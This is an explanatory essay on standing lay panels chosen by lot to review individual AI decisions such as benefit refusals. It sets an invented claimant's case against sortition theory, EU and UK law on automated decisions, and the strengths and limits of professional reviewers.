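# Randomly selected lay panels as standing reviewers of AI decisions

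## What a standing lay review panel would do

A standing lay review panel is a proposed public body in which ordinary people, chosen by lot and replaced at fixed intervals, hear challenges to individual high-stakes AI decisions. These are decisions that an AI system makes or largely determines and that seriously affect one person's liberty, health, income or rights, such as refusing a benefit or assigning a low priority score for medical treatment. Much like a jury, the members would hear both sides, confer and vote on whether the decision should stand.

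The usual safeguard today is an employee who can overrule the system. Adding a person to the process is unlikely by itself to prevent wrongful outcomes, according to *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor, the privacy authority for the EU's own institutions. A lay panel is one option for who else should review the decisions. Alternatives include trained professionals and the people the decisions affect.

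### Terms

Sortition means choosing people for a public task by lot. Organisers often balance the draw so that the group resembles the population in traits such as age, sex and education. Balancing matters a good deal for a small panel, because in a plain lottery for 11 seats, a group that makes up a tenth of the population gets no seat about 31% of the time (0.9^11).

A lay reviewer is a panel member with no professional training in law or in the subject of the case. Who counts as lay depends mostly on the case, so a nurse could be a lay reviewer of a bail decision but hardly of a medical one.

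The deployer is the agency or company that uses the AI system to make decisions. EU law defines the term slightly more widely, as any person or body using an AI system under its authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes (*Article 14*, artificialintelligenceact.eu). The provider, the firm that built the system, is often a different organisation. The deployer would appear before the panel even when the fault lay in the provider's software.

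In adversarial review, one side argues against the decision before the panel and the other defends it. The advantage is that members do not have to find the weak points on their own, but they depend on both advocates being competent.

A standing panel is a permanent reviewing body whose members change at fixed intervals, with nobody serving for more than a week. Courts have a similar structure, since the courthouse, the clerks and the rules of procedure stay when the jurors go home. In a standing panel, a permanent office would keep the files, summon the members, demand documents from the deployer and publish the verdicts, while the members who vote would change. DemocracyNext, an institute that promotes this style of decision-making, likewise treats sortition, deliberation and rotation as parts of one package.

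Short terms for members spread the burden over many people and give a deployer little time to win anyone over. Because the panel itself is permanent, a deployer cannot wait for it to dissolve, and claimants know where to go. Its office staff can also notice when the same fault turns up in forty files, a pattern that members serving for a single week could not see. The drawback is that memory and expertise then build up among the staff, who are not chosen by lot.

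### An invented case

The following case is invented, and so are all its figures.

A 54-year-old warehouse worker with a damaged spine applies for a disability benefit. The benefits agency uses an AI system that reads the application and the medical records, checks them against other databases and scores how far the condition limits daily life. Applicants who score at least 12 points are legally entitled to the benefit. The system gives her 9, and the agency sends her a refusal that no official has read.

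She appeals. The panel's office confirms that the case is within its remit and obtains the file from the agency, including the score and the reasons the system generated for it. The office also assigns her a challenger, a trained advocate it employs, who will argue against the refusal. An agency official will act as defender.

That week's panel has 11 members, who serve for five days. They spend Monday learning the benefit rules and the procedure, then hear twelve cases, three a day. The claimant's case comes up on Wednesday. The challenger points out that the score relies on a physiotherapist's note from a good week. A consultant's letter states that she cannot sit or stand for more than twenty minutes, but it was filed as a scanned image and the system never processed it. The defender replies that the physiotherapist's note is more recent, that the system's scores agree with those of human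 assessors in most files, and that the agency has to treat all claimants alike. The panel members question both, and the claimant speaks for herself.

The panel then decides whether the agency has shown that the refusal was correct under the benefit rules. If so, the panel upholds the refusal. Otherwise, the members can send the case back for a fresh decision or award the benefit themselves.

Eight of the 11 answer no. Nobody has assessed the consultant's letter yet, so the panel can't tell whether the right score is 10 or 14. It sends the case back to an official, who must read the letter. If the file had clearly supported 12 points, the panel could have overturned the refusal immediately.

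The panel was asked only whether the system was right about this claimant, not whether the benefit rules are fair or whether the agency should use AI at all. The defender's remark about agreement in most files is only weak evidence on that question, because a system that is usually right can still be wrong in a particular case.

### Design choices

Almost every step in that story could go another way, and the choices matter about as much as the decision to use lay people.

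The panel could hear appeals or review refusals chosen at random. Suppose the agency issues 1,000 refusals, of which 50 are wrong, and that 60% of the people wrongly refused appeal, compared with 10% of those rightly refused. The panel would receive 125 appeals, and 30 of them, or 24%, would concern real mistakes. If it reviewed 125 random refusals instead, about six would be wrong. Appeals are therefore a much more efficient way to find errors, but 20 wrongly refused people never appeal, and they may well be the people least able to. A panel that sees only appeals also cannot estimate how often the system fails. Reviewing a random sample would let it estimate that rate and would reach people who would never have complained.

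A third way for a case to reach the panel is an automatic trigger, for instance when a refusal would leave someone with no income or when the system's output has a low confidence score. The EDPS recommends confidence scores, and gives the example of a welfare system that should alert a person when income records conflict with what the applicant declared. It also cautions against assuming that systems will hand over unusual cases unprompted. In the invented case, a confidence trigger would probably have failed because the system had no indication that a letter was missing from its evidence.

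One panel hearing twelve cases a week for 50 weeks a year would decide 600 cases and need 550 people. An agency with 100,000 refusals and the same rate of appeal would need 21 such panels. Hearing every appeal in a large benefits system would therefore require a very large institution. A smaller institution would have to filter appeals, which would give much of the power to whoever runs the filter.

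The next choice is what the members see. At minimum, they would see the claimant's file. They could also see the score, the reasons for it, the system's known error rates and the outcomes of similar claims. Showing them more is not obviously better, because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Members could form a view of the file before seeing the score. That would protect their independence but lengthen hearings, and it would not have helped the warehouse worker much, whose challenger needed to know exactly what the system had and had not read. Deployers may also resist disclosure. When the exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to set British school grades in 2020, the Royal Statistical Society offered to help review it but, according to the EDPS, was met with non-disclosure agreements and little engagement.

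The burden of proof, the rule that says which side must convince the panel and how firmly, could decide the invented case by itself. There the agency had to show that its refusal was correct. It could not, because the letter was unread, so the refusal did not stand. If the burden were on the claimant instead, the refusal would stand, because she cannot prove that the letter would have earned her three more points. Where evidence is missing, as it often will be when a system has worked from incomplete records, this rule may matter more than who sits on the panel. Designers also have to settle how many of the 11 votes it takes to set aside a decision, since a panel that needs six would be a rather different institution from one that needs nine.

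The last question is whether the panel's verdicts are binding. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) sets out a six-level scale for how much power an authority has handed to a democratic process. The scale was designed for rules about AI, with rules on AI persuasion as the running example, but it adapts easily to verdicts on individuals.

| Level | Power of the democratic process | Applied to the refused benefit |
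|---|---|---|
| L0 | None; the authority decides alone | The agency reviews its own refusals |
| L1 | Informs the authority when the authority asks | The agency sends over a case when it likes and treats the answer as advice |
| L2 | Output takes effect unless the authority amends or vetoes it by a set procedure | The verdict stands unless the agency's head vetoes it on published grounds |
| L3 | Output binds | The agency must carry out the verdict, but still picks which cases to send |
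| L4 | A binding process starts automatically when a set condition holds | Every appeal by a claimant leads to a hearing and a binding verdict |
| L5 | Democratic bodies also govern when and how such processes run | Lay bodies set the panel's remit, triggers and procedure as well |

The hypothetical panel works at L4. The step up from L3 matters because a panel with binding powers but no control over which cases it reviews can spend its year on cases that the agency expects to win. The advisory group that Ofqual set up for its grading algorithm is at the weak end of the scale, since it had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted.

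Ovadya and colleagues warn that moving to a higher level of power with a deficient process can bind everyone to a badly made decision. They would first check the quality of the process, the authority's ability to hand over power, and public trust. L2 looks sensible for a pilot because each veto would leave a public record of where the agency and the panel disagree. Even at L4, a court could presumably still overrule the panel. A verdict about one unread letter helps one claimant, but the same fault may affect thousands of files, so a design might require the agency to look for similar cases after every successful challenge.

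### What the law already requires

Three sets of rules in Europe require some human review of automated decisions. None requires a panel, and two changed in 2026.

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, and the invented system would be one. The European Commission's *Essential Services*, a list of worked examples, includes a system that takes an application for social benefits, cross-checks it against external databases and generates a decision. Systems that flag applications for a fraud check or only make recommendations to a case handler also count. A tool that only summarises medical reports does not, as long as the case handler must still go through the relevant information in the reports. This boundary matters for a panel's remit because the claimant would have suffered the same harm from a system outside the high-risk rules if a hurried official had relied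 on a summary that left out the consultant's letter.

Article 14 of the Act (European Commission, *Article 14*) requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, stay alert to automation bias, override or disregard the output in any particular case, and stop the system. Article 26 requires deployers to give this work to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The only systems for which Article 14 requires two people to verify the result separately are those for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition.

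Such oversight differs from a lay panel's work because Article 14 concerns people who watch a system in operation and can step in. A panel that meets weeks after a refusal cannot replace them, and 11 people with a day's instruction would struggle to meet the standard of competence in Article 26. The panel would be an additional remedy. *Article 86* of the Act lets a person seriously affected by a decision based on a listed high-risk system demand a clear explanation from the deployer, covering the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This explanation would help people bring challenges to the panel, but the article does not give them an appeal.

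Most of these duties do not apply yet. They were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. It came into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) lists delay in writing the technical standards as one reason for the postponement. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk uses such as benefits, and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. The amended Article 111, reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, gives public authorities whose systems are already running by then until 2 August 2030, unless they significantly change the design. Article 86 was not postponed, so on its face it has applied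 since August 2026. However, it relies on a classification of high-risk systems that starts only in December 2027, so a claimant who invoked it today could expect a dispute over whether it applies yet.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already covers decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. EDRi (2026), a network of European digital rights groups, describes it as a prohibition with limited exceptions. If the exception is based on a contract or the person's consent, that person can demand human intervention, state their view and contest the outcome. If it is based on a statute authorising the automation, which a benefits agency would probably need, the statute must provide suitable safeguards.

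The word "solely" weakens Article 22, because an agency can have an official sign each refusal and argue that the article no longer applies. The EDPS considers a process effectively automated if the human accepts the output because a machine produced it, though it does not offer this view as a legal interpretation.

The European Commission proposed to loosen Article 22 as part of a wider revision of digital law. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reported that an early compromise draft among the member states dropped that change. The member states settled their common position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reports that negotiations with the European Parliament come next. The old Article 22 remains the law for now.

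The United Kingdom, by contrast, has relaxed its rules. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK's version of the GDPR with new Articles 22A to 22D on 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". The safeguards include the chance to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the decision. The relaxation does not cover decisions that use special category data (Lewis Silkin, 2026). Health data is in that category, so a disability claim would fall under the stricter regime, which the UK data protection regulator's draft guidance treats separately, according to Slaughter and May.

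Under all three regimes, a single competent official who actually examines the file can provide the required human involvement. Governments may add a lay panel, but the regimes don't encourage them to.

### Panels and citizens' assemblies

Much of the recent interest in lay people and AI concerns citizens' assemblies rather than standing review panels. An assembly brings together a representative group, usually chosen by lot, to deliberate on a matter of policy. One prominent proposal is *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore 2026), a September 2026 essay by the Yale political scientist Hélène Landemore with Audrey Tang, formerly Taiwan's digital minister. Heads of leading AI companies have publicly agreed that development may be moving too fast, but Landemore and Tang argue that none of them can safely slow down alone, and that neither can Washington or Beijing. They compare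 this to a stag hunt, in which everyone would gain most from cooperating but each gives up once they doubt the others. The parties therefore need assurance, which requires verification and a witness whom all sides believe. Evaluators engaged by the companies to judge them against their own thresholds cannot reassure a rival. Landemore and Tang propose an assembly that reflects humanity's diversity and is independent of both the companies and national governments.

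Tang returned to the subject in October in an interview for the legal publication Lawfare, *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance*, which Frazier (2026) introduces by observing that polls give only broad indications of what the public wants from regulation. Citizens' Track on AI is campaigning to put community assemblies and global deliberation at the centre of international AI governance. AI companies have also run experiments, and Ovadya and colleagues list Meta's Community Forums and Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI among them. In the Anthropic project, a roughly representative group of Americans proposed and rated principles for a model to follow, and the company used one of the resulting clauses in training a model that it released.

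All of these ask the public what the rules should be. A standing lay review panel would take the rules as given and judge whether they were applied correctly in one person's case. An assembly can take months over a single question and hand its recommendations to somebody else, whereas a panel has an hour or two for each case and a claimant waiting for an answer. A panel also has a weaker claim to represent the public, because 11 people are too few to resemble a population, even with a balanced draw, as an assembly of a hundred or more plausibly can. The 550 people who serve over a year might resemble one, but each claimant meets only 11 of them. Landemore and Tang's point about the credible witness still applies, since a claimant has as little reason to trust reviewers the agency picked as one AI company has to trust another's evaluators.

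As of late 2026, no public body appears to run a permanent panel of randomly chosen people who rule on individual AI decisions. Governments and companies have used lay groups for advice on AI policy, and scholars have proposed citizen oversight juries. The closest example in daily operation may be a private one, the user juries that voted on disputes at the Chinese shopping site Taobao. Evidence about how a panel would perform therefore has to come from institutions that share some of its features. Criminal juries are lay and randomly selected, but they disband after one case. In mixed courts, professional and lay judges decide cases together. Police oversight boards are permanent and oversee an organisation with strong reasons to resist them, but their members are seldom chosen by lottery.

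## The case for reviewers chosen by lot

The best-developed argument for choosing reviewers by lot is that people picked by lottery for a few days' service are harder to influence. Whoever appoints reviewers can appoint friendly ones, and anyone who might offer a reviewer a good job next year has some influence over this year's verdicts. The argument does not depend on ordinary people being wise or on the reviewers resembling the population.

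The political scientist Samuel Bagg, in *Sortition as Anti-Corruption* (2022), contrasts this argument with a more popular one, that bodies chosen by lot think like the public and so ought to make its laws. Bagg believes the popular argument misreads history. Athens and the Italian city republics used lotteries mainly to stop any faction from packing the public offices, and most historical lotteries drew from a fairly small pool, so the people chosen did not represent the population. Delannoi, Dowlen and Stone, in *The Lottery as a Democratic Institution* (2013), likewise conclude that lot works best for choosing "impartial guardians" of the political system, and they doubt that resemblance to the public can justify a body as small as a 12-member jury. Under the anti-corruption argument, it therefore matters little that a panel of 11 is too small to represent the public.

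### Citizen oversight juries

Bagg proposes a citizen oversight jury, roughly a trial jury for administrative rulings. It would guard against capture, in which an overseer comes to serve those it oversees or some other private interest. The state would draw people at random and require them to serve for a few weeks at most. After hearing an advocate for each side, the jurors would decide only whether the ruling's opponents had shown that the officials behind it favoured a private interest at the public's expense. If they had, the jury could overturn the ruling or, in a weaker version of the proposal, send it to judges, experts or legislators to reconsider.

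Lawmakers would set the standard in advance and could vary it by subject. Challengers to a defence contract might have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the winning firm manipulated the officials. Challengers to a large merger might only have to show some harm to the public, whether or not anyone set out to capture the regulator. The jurors would not need to know the ideal ruling. Bagg points out that everybody can be sure the right auction design for broadcasting frequencies does not include a bribe to the auctioneer, even though nobody can be sure which design will raise the most money.

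Outside groups with standing to appeal could bring cases, or review could be automatic, for instance when a contract exceeded a certain value. Bagg values deterrence even more than the verdicts, since officials who expect a jury should do fewer favours. Deterrence would be weaker in a mass benefits system. One panel hearing 600 cases a year would review 0.6% of an agency's 100,000 refusals, so the agency would have little to fear unless losing one case had wider consequences, such as a duty to check other files for the same fault.

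### Three routes to capture

The simplest way to influence reviewers is to influence who is chosen. Private interests can press the minister who appoints overseers, and money can shape elections. A benefits agency that picked its own review panel could choose sympathetic members and would have little need to pressure them afterwards. A lottery prevents this unless someone tampers with the draw, which is difficult because the procedure is simple and easy to watch.

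Career incentives can influence reviewers after they are appointed. Regulators may hope for well-paid posts at the firms they regulate, or may want to stay on good terms with influential people. An AI vendor is an obvious future employer for a specialist in auditing algorithms, but not for a bus driver who spends one week on a panel. The vendor could still bribe or threaten the bus driver, but Bagg considers these crude methods far easier to police than a vague prospect of employment. Courts already protect jurors with anonymity, media blackouts and monitoring after the trial.

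The remaining route is the shared blind spots of a political class. People who work in politics and administration tend to defer more to experts and to care more about ideological consistency. Bagg grants that these habits probably do more good than harm, but they become dangerous when the experts are all wrong. In a benefits agency, officials might all believe that the system beats human assessors on average, so an odd score is probably right. Those who had bought the system and defended it for years might not think to check whether it had processed the consultant's letter.

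This third part of the argument is the least certain to apply to AI decisions. Bagg gives reasons to think that professionals share certain biases, but lay people have biases too, which may include trusting a computer's output too much.

A lottery also protects only the people it selects, and only until they are selected. Delannoi and colleagues propose that members take office immediately and that controls limit who can approach them. A standing panel's permanent office would still train the members, schedule the cases and employ the claimant's advocate, and all of its staff would have career interests.

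Whether service is compulsory also matters. Bagg counts self-selection among the methods that allow outside influence, and Delannoi and colleagues warn that a small group with unusual views can be heavily overrepresented among volunteers. Citizens' assemblies still normally rely on volunteers. In *Debating Sortition* (Hennig, Lafont and colleagues, 2023), Brett Hennig of the Sortition Foundation, a non-profit that recruits for assemblies, describes a typical process in which organisers send out 10,000 invitations, get replies from far too many highly educated people, and hold a second draw to correct the imbalance. Sonia Bussu, who studies public participation, objects that some people appear on no register and never receive the letter, while others throw it away because they distrust whoever sent it. The second draw cannot include people who never replied, so a voluntary panel would probably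 have too few members who have learned from experience to distrust a benefits agency. Compulsory service would bring in many of these people, though not those missing from the registers.

### Excluding bad reasons by excluding all reasons

Bagg's argument about selection builds on the work of the political theorist Peter Stone. In *The Luck of the Draw* (Stone, 2011), Stone argues that lotteries are distinctive for their "sanitizing effect", which keeps reasons of every kind out of a choice. To appoint the most competent reviewers, somebody has to judge competence, and favouritism can influence that judgement. A procedure that allows good reasons will allow bad ones too. A lottery excludes both, so it makes sense when keeping out the bad reasons matters more than losing the good ones.

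Some invented figures illustrate the trade-off. Suppose expert reviewers decide 90% of cases correctly when they are independent but 60% when the deployer has captured them, and that a lay panel, which nobody captures, decides 80% correctly. If *p* is the probability of capture, the experts' expected accuracy is 0.9 − 0.3*p*, so the lay panel does better once *p* exceeds one third. If the panel decided 85% correctly, that threshold would fall to one sixth. The argument therefore depends heavily on how well lay people judge these cases, which Stone's reasoning cannot establish. A claimant might reasonably prefer the lay panel even at a somewhat lower *p*, because the extra mistakes of captured reviewers would mostly favour the deployer, while honest mistakes could favour either side.

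Panel members are chosen at random, but they hear evidence and argument before they decide. Delannoi and colleagues call it a fallacy to assume that a whole process must be unreasoned because one stage of it is. Stone's logic could also extend to assigning panels and advocates by lottery. An agency that could choose which week's panel heard a case, or which of the office's advocates opposed it, would regain some of the influence that the draw had taken away.

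Athens shows that choosing members by lot may not be enough to keep a panel above suspicion. According to Aristotle's *Athenian Constitution*, written in the fourth century BC, the Council of Five Hundred, whose members the city chose by lot for a year, used to decide on plans for public buildings and on the contract for making the robe of Athena. It lost both tasks to a jury, also chosen by lot, because people thought it had shown favouritism. Aristotle adds that small bodies are easier to corrupt than large ones, by money or by influence. A standing panel of eleven is very small by that standard, so it would have to rely on its short terms to guard against corruption.

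### Oversight instead of legislation

Bagg would not let randomly chosen people write laws. Legislation has no fixed agenda, and because money is limited, a choice about one policy affects the others. Members would need years of training to form independent views on all these policies, and whoever provided the training could steer them. Shorter terms would make them easier to steer, because people who know less depend more on the facilitators. Giving each group a single topic wouldn't help either, because someone would still have to decide behind the scenes which topics deserved the money.

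Reviewing one decision is a far smaller job. The law being applied supplies the criteria, so members can learn what they need in days. Most of their information comes from openly partisan advocates, and nobody can present an interest as neutral advice. In some cases, Bagg would let such juries replace judges or expert panels in deciding whether capture has occurred. They would not replace every other safeguard, and most policymakers would still be elected or appointed. Bagg takes most seriously the concern that any new body able to block decisions may obstruct reform and entrench the status quo. The case for oversight juries rests on theory and historical analogy, and Bagg concludes that governments should cautiously try them out.

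### Which questions about an AI decision are narrow enough?

A standing panel would face a different question from Bagg's jurors, who ask whether officials favoured a private interest. In the invented benefit case, nobody had favoured anyone, and the panel had to decide only whether the refusal was correct.

Half of the argument still holds after this change. An agency that has announced savings from automation and a vendor that wants its contract renewed both have reason to want refusals upheld, so claimants need reviewers whom neither can choose or reward. That is true even if the original decision was an honest mistake. The other half of the argument is that lay people can do the job after a few days' preparation. This holds only where the question stays narrow, and "was the decision correct?" covers very different kinds of questions.

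| Question before the panel | Narrow enough? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Did the system process every document in the file? | Yes | The file and the system's logs should settle it |
| Do the stated reasons match the documents? | Yes | Members can compare the two |
| Does the claimant reach the legal threshold of 12 points? | Often | The rules fix the standard, but applying it may take medical judgement |
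| Is this patient's priority score right? | Seldom | Moving one patient up moves others down, and they are not at the hearing |
| Was 35% the right estimate of a defendant's risk of reoffending? | No | One person's file can reveal a wrong input, but it cannot show that a probability was wrong |
| Does the system treat different groups fairly? | No | Members would first have to choose between rival ideas of fairness |

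The priority score is the awkward case because changing one patient's score also affects others on the waiting list. If a panel moves a patient from 40th to 10th, 30 other people each drop a place, and the members have not heard from any of them. The same interdependence makes Bagg wary of lay legislators. A hospital could ask the panel only whether the score rested on the right test results and followed the published criteria. The panel would then check the facts but give no second opinion on how urgent the case was.

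Bagg's reasoning also gives stronger support to letting a panel set a refusal aside than to letting it award the benefit, except where the file plainly settles the matter. People can often tell that an outcome is wrong without knowing which outcome is right, and the members in the invented case were in that position.

Two of Bagg's assumptions are weaker when the case concerns a single claimant. In a dispute over a merger or a defence contract, the challenger is likely to be a rival firm or a campaign group with money and motive. A disabled warehouse worker has only an advocate assigned by the panel's office, who depends on that office for salary and promotion. Outside lawyers paid a fixed fee from public funds would be more independent.

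Prejudice is the other difficulty. In reply to worries about racist juries, Bagg suggests that racial prejudice is less likely to distort judgements about political capture, and that judges and prosecutors may be no less racist than jurors. The first reply does not help much when panel members are looking at a particular person with an accent, a skin colour and a disability. The second still applies, but it is a reason to distrust everybody rather than to prefer a lottery.

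### Models closer to a standing body

The Athenian audit is the oldest precedent for a permanent institution with changing members, unlike a citizen oversight jury, which disbands after its case. Ten auditors chosen by lot, with ten assistants, examined the accounts of everyone who had held office and brought them before a court. According to Aristotle's *The Athenian Constitution*, an official convicted of embezzlement had to repay ten times the sum. After an official passed the audit, anyone could complain within three days by writing the official's name, the alleged offence and a suggested penalty on a whitened tablet and handing it to an examiner who sat in public during market hours. If the examiner found the charge convincing, he passed it to other magistrates, and in public cases a jury gave the final judgement.

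This arrangement combined an automatic review with a complaints procedure, much as a modern panel might combine random checks with appeals. The city also chose the examiners by lot, one from each tribe. Whoever filters the appeals holds much of the power, so a modern panel might give that job to a similar small, rotating group instead of the permanent staff. Aristotle describes the rules but does not say how much embezzlement they prevented. It is also easier to check whether accounts balance than to answer most of the questions an AI decision raises.

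Athens even had something close to the disability case. The law granted two obols a day to people with very little property who were too disabled to work, and the Council of Five Hundred, whose members were chosen by lot, examined the claimants and decided who qualified. It made these decisions itself rather than reviewing someone else's.

Bruno Leipold's modern proposal, *Constituency Juries* (Leipold, 2025), gives more detail about rotation. Each member of parliament would answer to about 50 randomly chosen constituents. Service would be compulsory and last three months, with a third of the jurors replaced after each monthly session. Jurors would spend most of a week preparing, then question the representative in public. They could pass a motion of censure or trigger a recall election, in which voters decide whether the representative keeps the seat.

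Leipold rejected the idea of having jurors serve for only one session, even though it would leave lobbyists almost no time to find them. Jurors would have only their prior knowledge and what the politician told them, and many would defer to the professional. Issues would also get lost between sessions. If terms overlap, experienced jurors can help train new ones, which makes everyone less dependent on the staff.

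The same objection applies to a panel whose members all arrive on Monday and leave on Friday. Three-week terms, with a third of the members replaced each week, would keep some experienced members on the panel, but they would also triple the time a deployer has to try to influence any one member. Under another of Leipold's safeguards, a recall would need a majority at two consecutive sessions, so that new jurors had a say and one unusual draw could not end a career. A panel could adopt a similar rule without lengthening anyone's service. For example, an order to search thousands of files for a fault might take effect only if the following week's panel confirmed it.

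Leipold would let jurors choose their own criteria for judging a representative, because citizens disagree about what a good representative does, whereas Bagg would have the law set the criteria. An AI review panel has to follow Bagg, because whether a claimant receives a legal entitlement should not depend on who that week's members think deserves help.

Those who would be reviewed may also oppose such panels before they are set up. In 2006 Ségolène Royal, then seeking the Socialist nomination for the French presidency, suggested that politicians should account for their work to citizens' juries. Polling found 59% of the public in favour and 34% against, but politicians of several parties, including her own, attacked the idea, and Leipold recounts that she withdrew it within a week.

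The proposals closest in subject matter are for citizens' councils on algorithms. Ugur Aytac describes one in detail in *Big Tech, Algorithmic Power, and Democratic Control* and credits Carugati and Levi with a similar, briefer proposal. In Aytac's version, each of the biggest search and social media companies would have a board of 51 people, chosen by a balanced lottery for three years, with a third replaced every year. The board could freeze an algorithm, veto a new one or commission a replacement. It would hold debates between opposing experts so that members could hear each side's claims challenged.

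Aytac uses Bagg's account of capture to defend the boards, but the boards lack most of the features Bagg relies on. Members would serve for years, set their own agenda and decide how platforms should distribute public attention, which is much closer to legislating than to judging a case. Ten experts, each appointed by a different political party, would organise their training, so influence over selection would return through the advisers. The philosopher Cristina Lafont objects in *Debating Sortition* that nobody can vote such members out, and this objection is also stronger against people who govern a platform for three years than against people who decide twelve cases and then leave.

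Aytac would place the boards inside the companies, partly because after-the-fact checks tend to lag behind fast-changing technology. A standing review panel would have the same weakness. It could give the warehouse worker a new decision, but the system would keep skipping scanned letters until someone with power over it made the agency fix it.

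## The case for trained and accountable reviewers

Trained reviewers might be able both to send the warehouse worker's claim back and to find out why the system skipped her letter, while a lay panel could do only the first. An experienced caseworker knows that a claim for a damaged spine usually comes with a consultant's letter, and would wonder where it was. An appeal tribunal or a specialist judge regularly hears such claims and can compare this refusal with hundreds of others. A technical auditor could run the system again with the letter typed out and see whether the score changed. These reviewers have careers and reputations, so an employer or a professional body can act against the careless ones.

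### Who answers for a bad verdict

Lay panels look weakest on accountability. Cristina Lafont and Nadia Urbinati, in *The Lottocratic Mentality* (2024), argue that citizens can criticise people chosen by lot but have "no formal accountability mechanism at their disposal" to restrain or steer them. Dmitri Landa and Ryan Pevnick likewise objected in 2021 that people can protest against a randomly selected body but cannot remove or punish its members. Bagenstos, in *Lottocracy as a Protector of Democracy?* (2026), quotes both pairs and another scholar, who calls this the main objection to sortition.

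Bagg wants reviewers who have nothing to gain from anyone once their service ends. The objection is that such reviewers also face no consequences for doing the job badly. An elected official who wants another term has to consider how voters will judge her decisions, and a caseworker has to consider how her manager will judge hers. A panel member who sleeps through hearings still goes back to his ordinary job afterward, whatever the claimant thinks of him.

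How much this counts against lay reviewers depends on who would do the job instead. The obvious alternative to an assembly chosen by lot is an elected one, but the alternative to a lay panel is a judge or tribunal, and most legal systems deliberately make it hard to dismiss judges over unpopular verdicts. In any particular case, a judge is accountable mainly because the hearing follows rules, the judgment gives reasons and a higher court can overturn it. Procedure and appeal constrain jurors too, but juries in English-speaking countries usually give no reasons. A standing panel would have to explain each verdict in writing, or a court would have little to examine on appeal.

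A 2018 amendment to Michigan's constitution gave the final say over electoral maps to a commission that the state draws at random from applicants. A federal court later struck down several of the commission's Detroit-area districts as unconstitutional racial gerrymanders. According to Bagenstos, who helped draft the amendment, the commissioners had followed their voting-rights experts, who wrongly told them to keep the Black share of the voting-age population between 35% and 45%. Bagenstos says they did this against their own judgement and despite loud objections from Detroit residents. The commission had worked almost entirely in public, but that alone did not prevent the mistake, which the court then corrected.

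A court can only correct the verdicts that somebody challenges, though, and a person who has just lost a benefits case may not have the money or energy to appeal. An appeal also reveals little about the reviewers. Professionals leave a record that outsiders can check. In Australia, researchers at Macquarie University found that one federal judge had rejected 830 of 844 applications for review of migration decisions, and that 91 of those rulings had been overturned on appeal. The court replied that the judge was receiving mentoring. Nobody could compile such a record for a panel member who serves for only twelve cases.

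The Australian case is an imperfect example of accountability, because newspapers had reported a rejection rate of over 99% for the same judge four years earlier. A person with equally fixed views on an 11-member panel would have one vote for one week.

### What competence would take

The AI Act's requirement that overseers have competence, training, authority and support seems to favour professionals, and judges look better qualified than most. *Judges-in-the-loop?* (Banks, 2026) examines what the oversight duty would mean for judges who use AI decision-support systems. Such a judge has to review every output and decide whether to defer to it, disregard it or override it. Banks considers judges' responsibilities, skills, motivations and biases, concludes that the task is too big for them alone, and proposes a different way of involving them in oversight.

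*Operationalising human oversight of AI-supported judicial decision-making*, the outline of an AlgoSoc doctoral project, says that users of a judicial AI system need enough information and independence to review both its decisions and the data behind them. In the disability case, a reviewer would need to know the benefit rules, something about spinal injuries, and which kinds of file the system can read. Few judges would know the last of these. The outline also warns that judges may use their discretion so differently that the courts lose whatever consistency automation had given them. Courts can't easily experiment to find a better arrangement when people's liberty is at stake.

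Judges have had trouble with the technical side of cases about automated systems, even when lawyers argue them in full. *Humans in the loop* (Wagner, Kuebler and Zalnieriute, 2025) describes an analysis of a 2022 judgment by the EU's highest court on algorithmic profiling at borders. The analysis found that courts struggle to assess the risks of automated systems and to prescribe clear safeguards.

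No single professional or lay reviewer has all the competence needed to review AI decisions. *From human-in-the-loop to institutional oversight of judicial decision support systems* (2026) proposes dedicated bodies that would handle both the design of a system and the review of its outputs, because individual judges may lack full control over the systems they use. Such a body could employ a lawyer, a doctor and an engineer, which probably makes it the strongest professional alternative to lay panels.

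Reviewers' competence may also fade. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) argues that people lose hands-on familiarity with the work as the AI systems they supervise overtake them. A caseworker who assessed claims for ten years before the agency bought its system might notice a missing consultant's letter that her successor, who has only ever checked the system's scores, might overlook. An agency that relies on professional reviewers would therefore have to keep giving them some cases to decide from scratch.

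### How well professionals check algorithms

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) made the general case against relying on human overseers. It surveyed 41 policies from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by machine, 14 emphasised that officials must keep their discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human input. The policies rarely cited evidence that people could do the oversight described, and Green argues that the great majority of studies suggest they cannot.

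Automation bias is a large part of the problem, and it affects experts too. It can lead a person to overlook something because the machine raised no alert, as an official might overlook the unread letter. It can also lead a person to follow the machine's advice despite contrary evidence. Police in London who used live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. Training reduces the bias but does not remove it. Explanations can make it worse, because they sometimes persuade people to trust a wrong recommendation.

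The mechanism may lie partly in how an agency describes its software. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) examines a public register's entry for Avola, a tool that supports caseworkers. The register stresses that the caseworker has the final say. The paper calls this reassurance comforting but shaky, since caseworkers may believe that the tool simply applies the law and so has no bias to look for. The paper analyzes this risk without measuring what caseworkers did.

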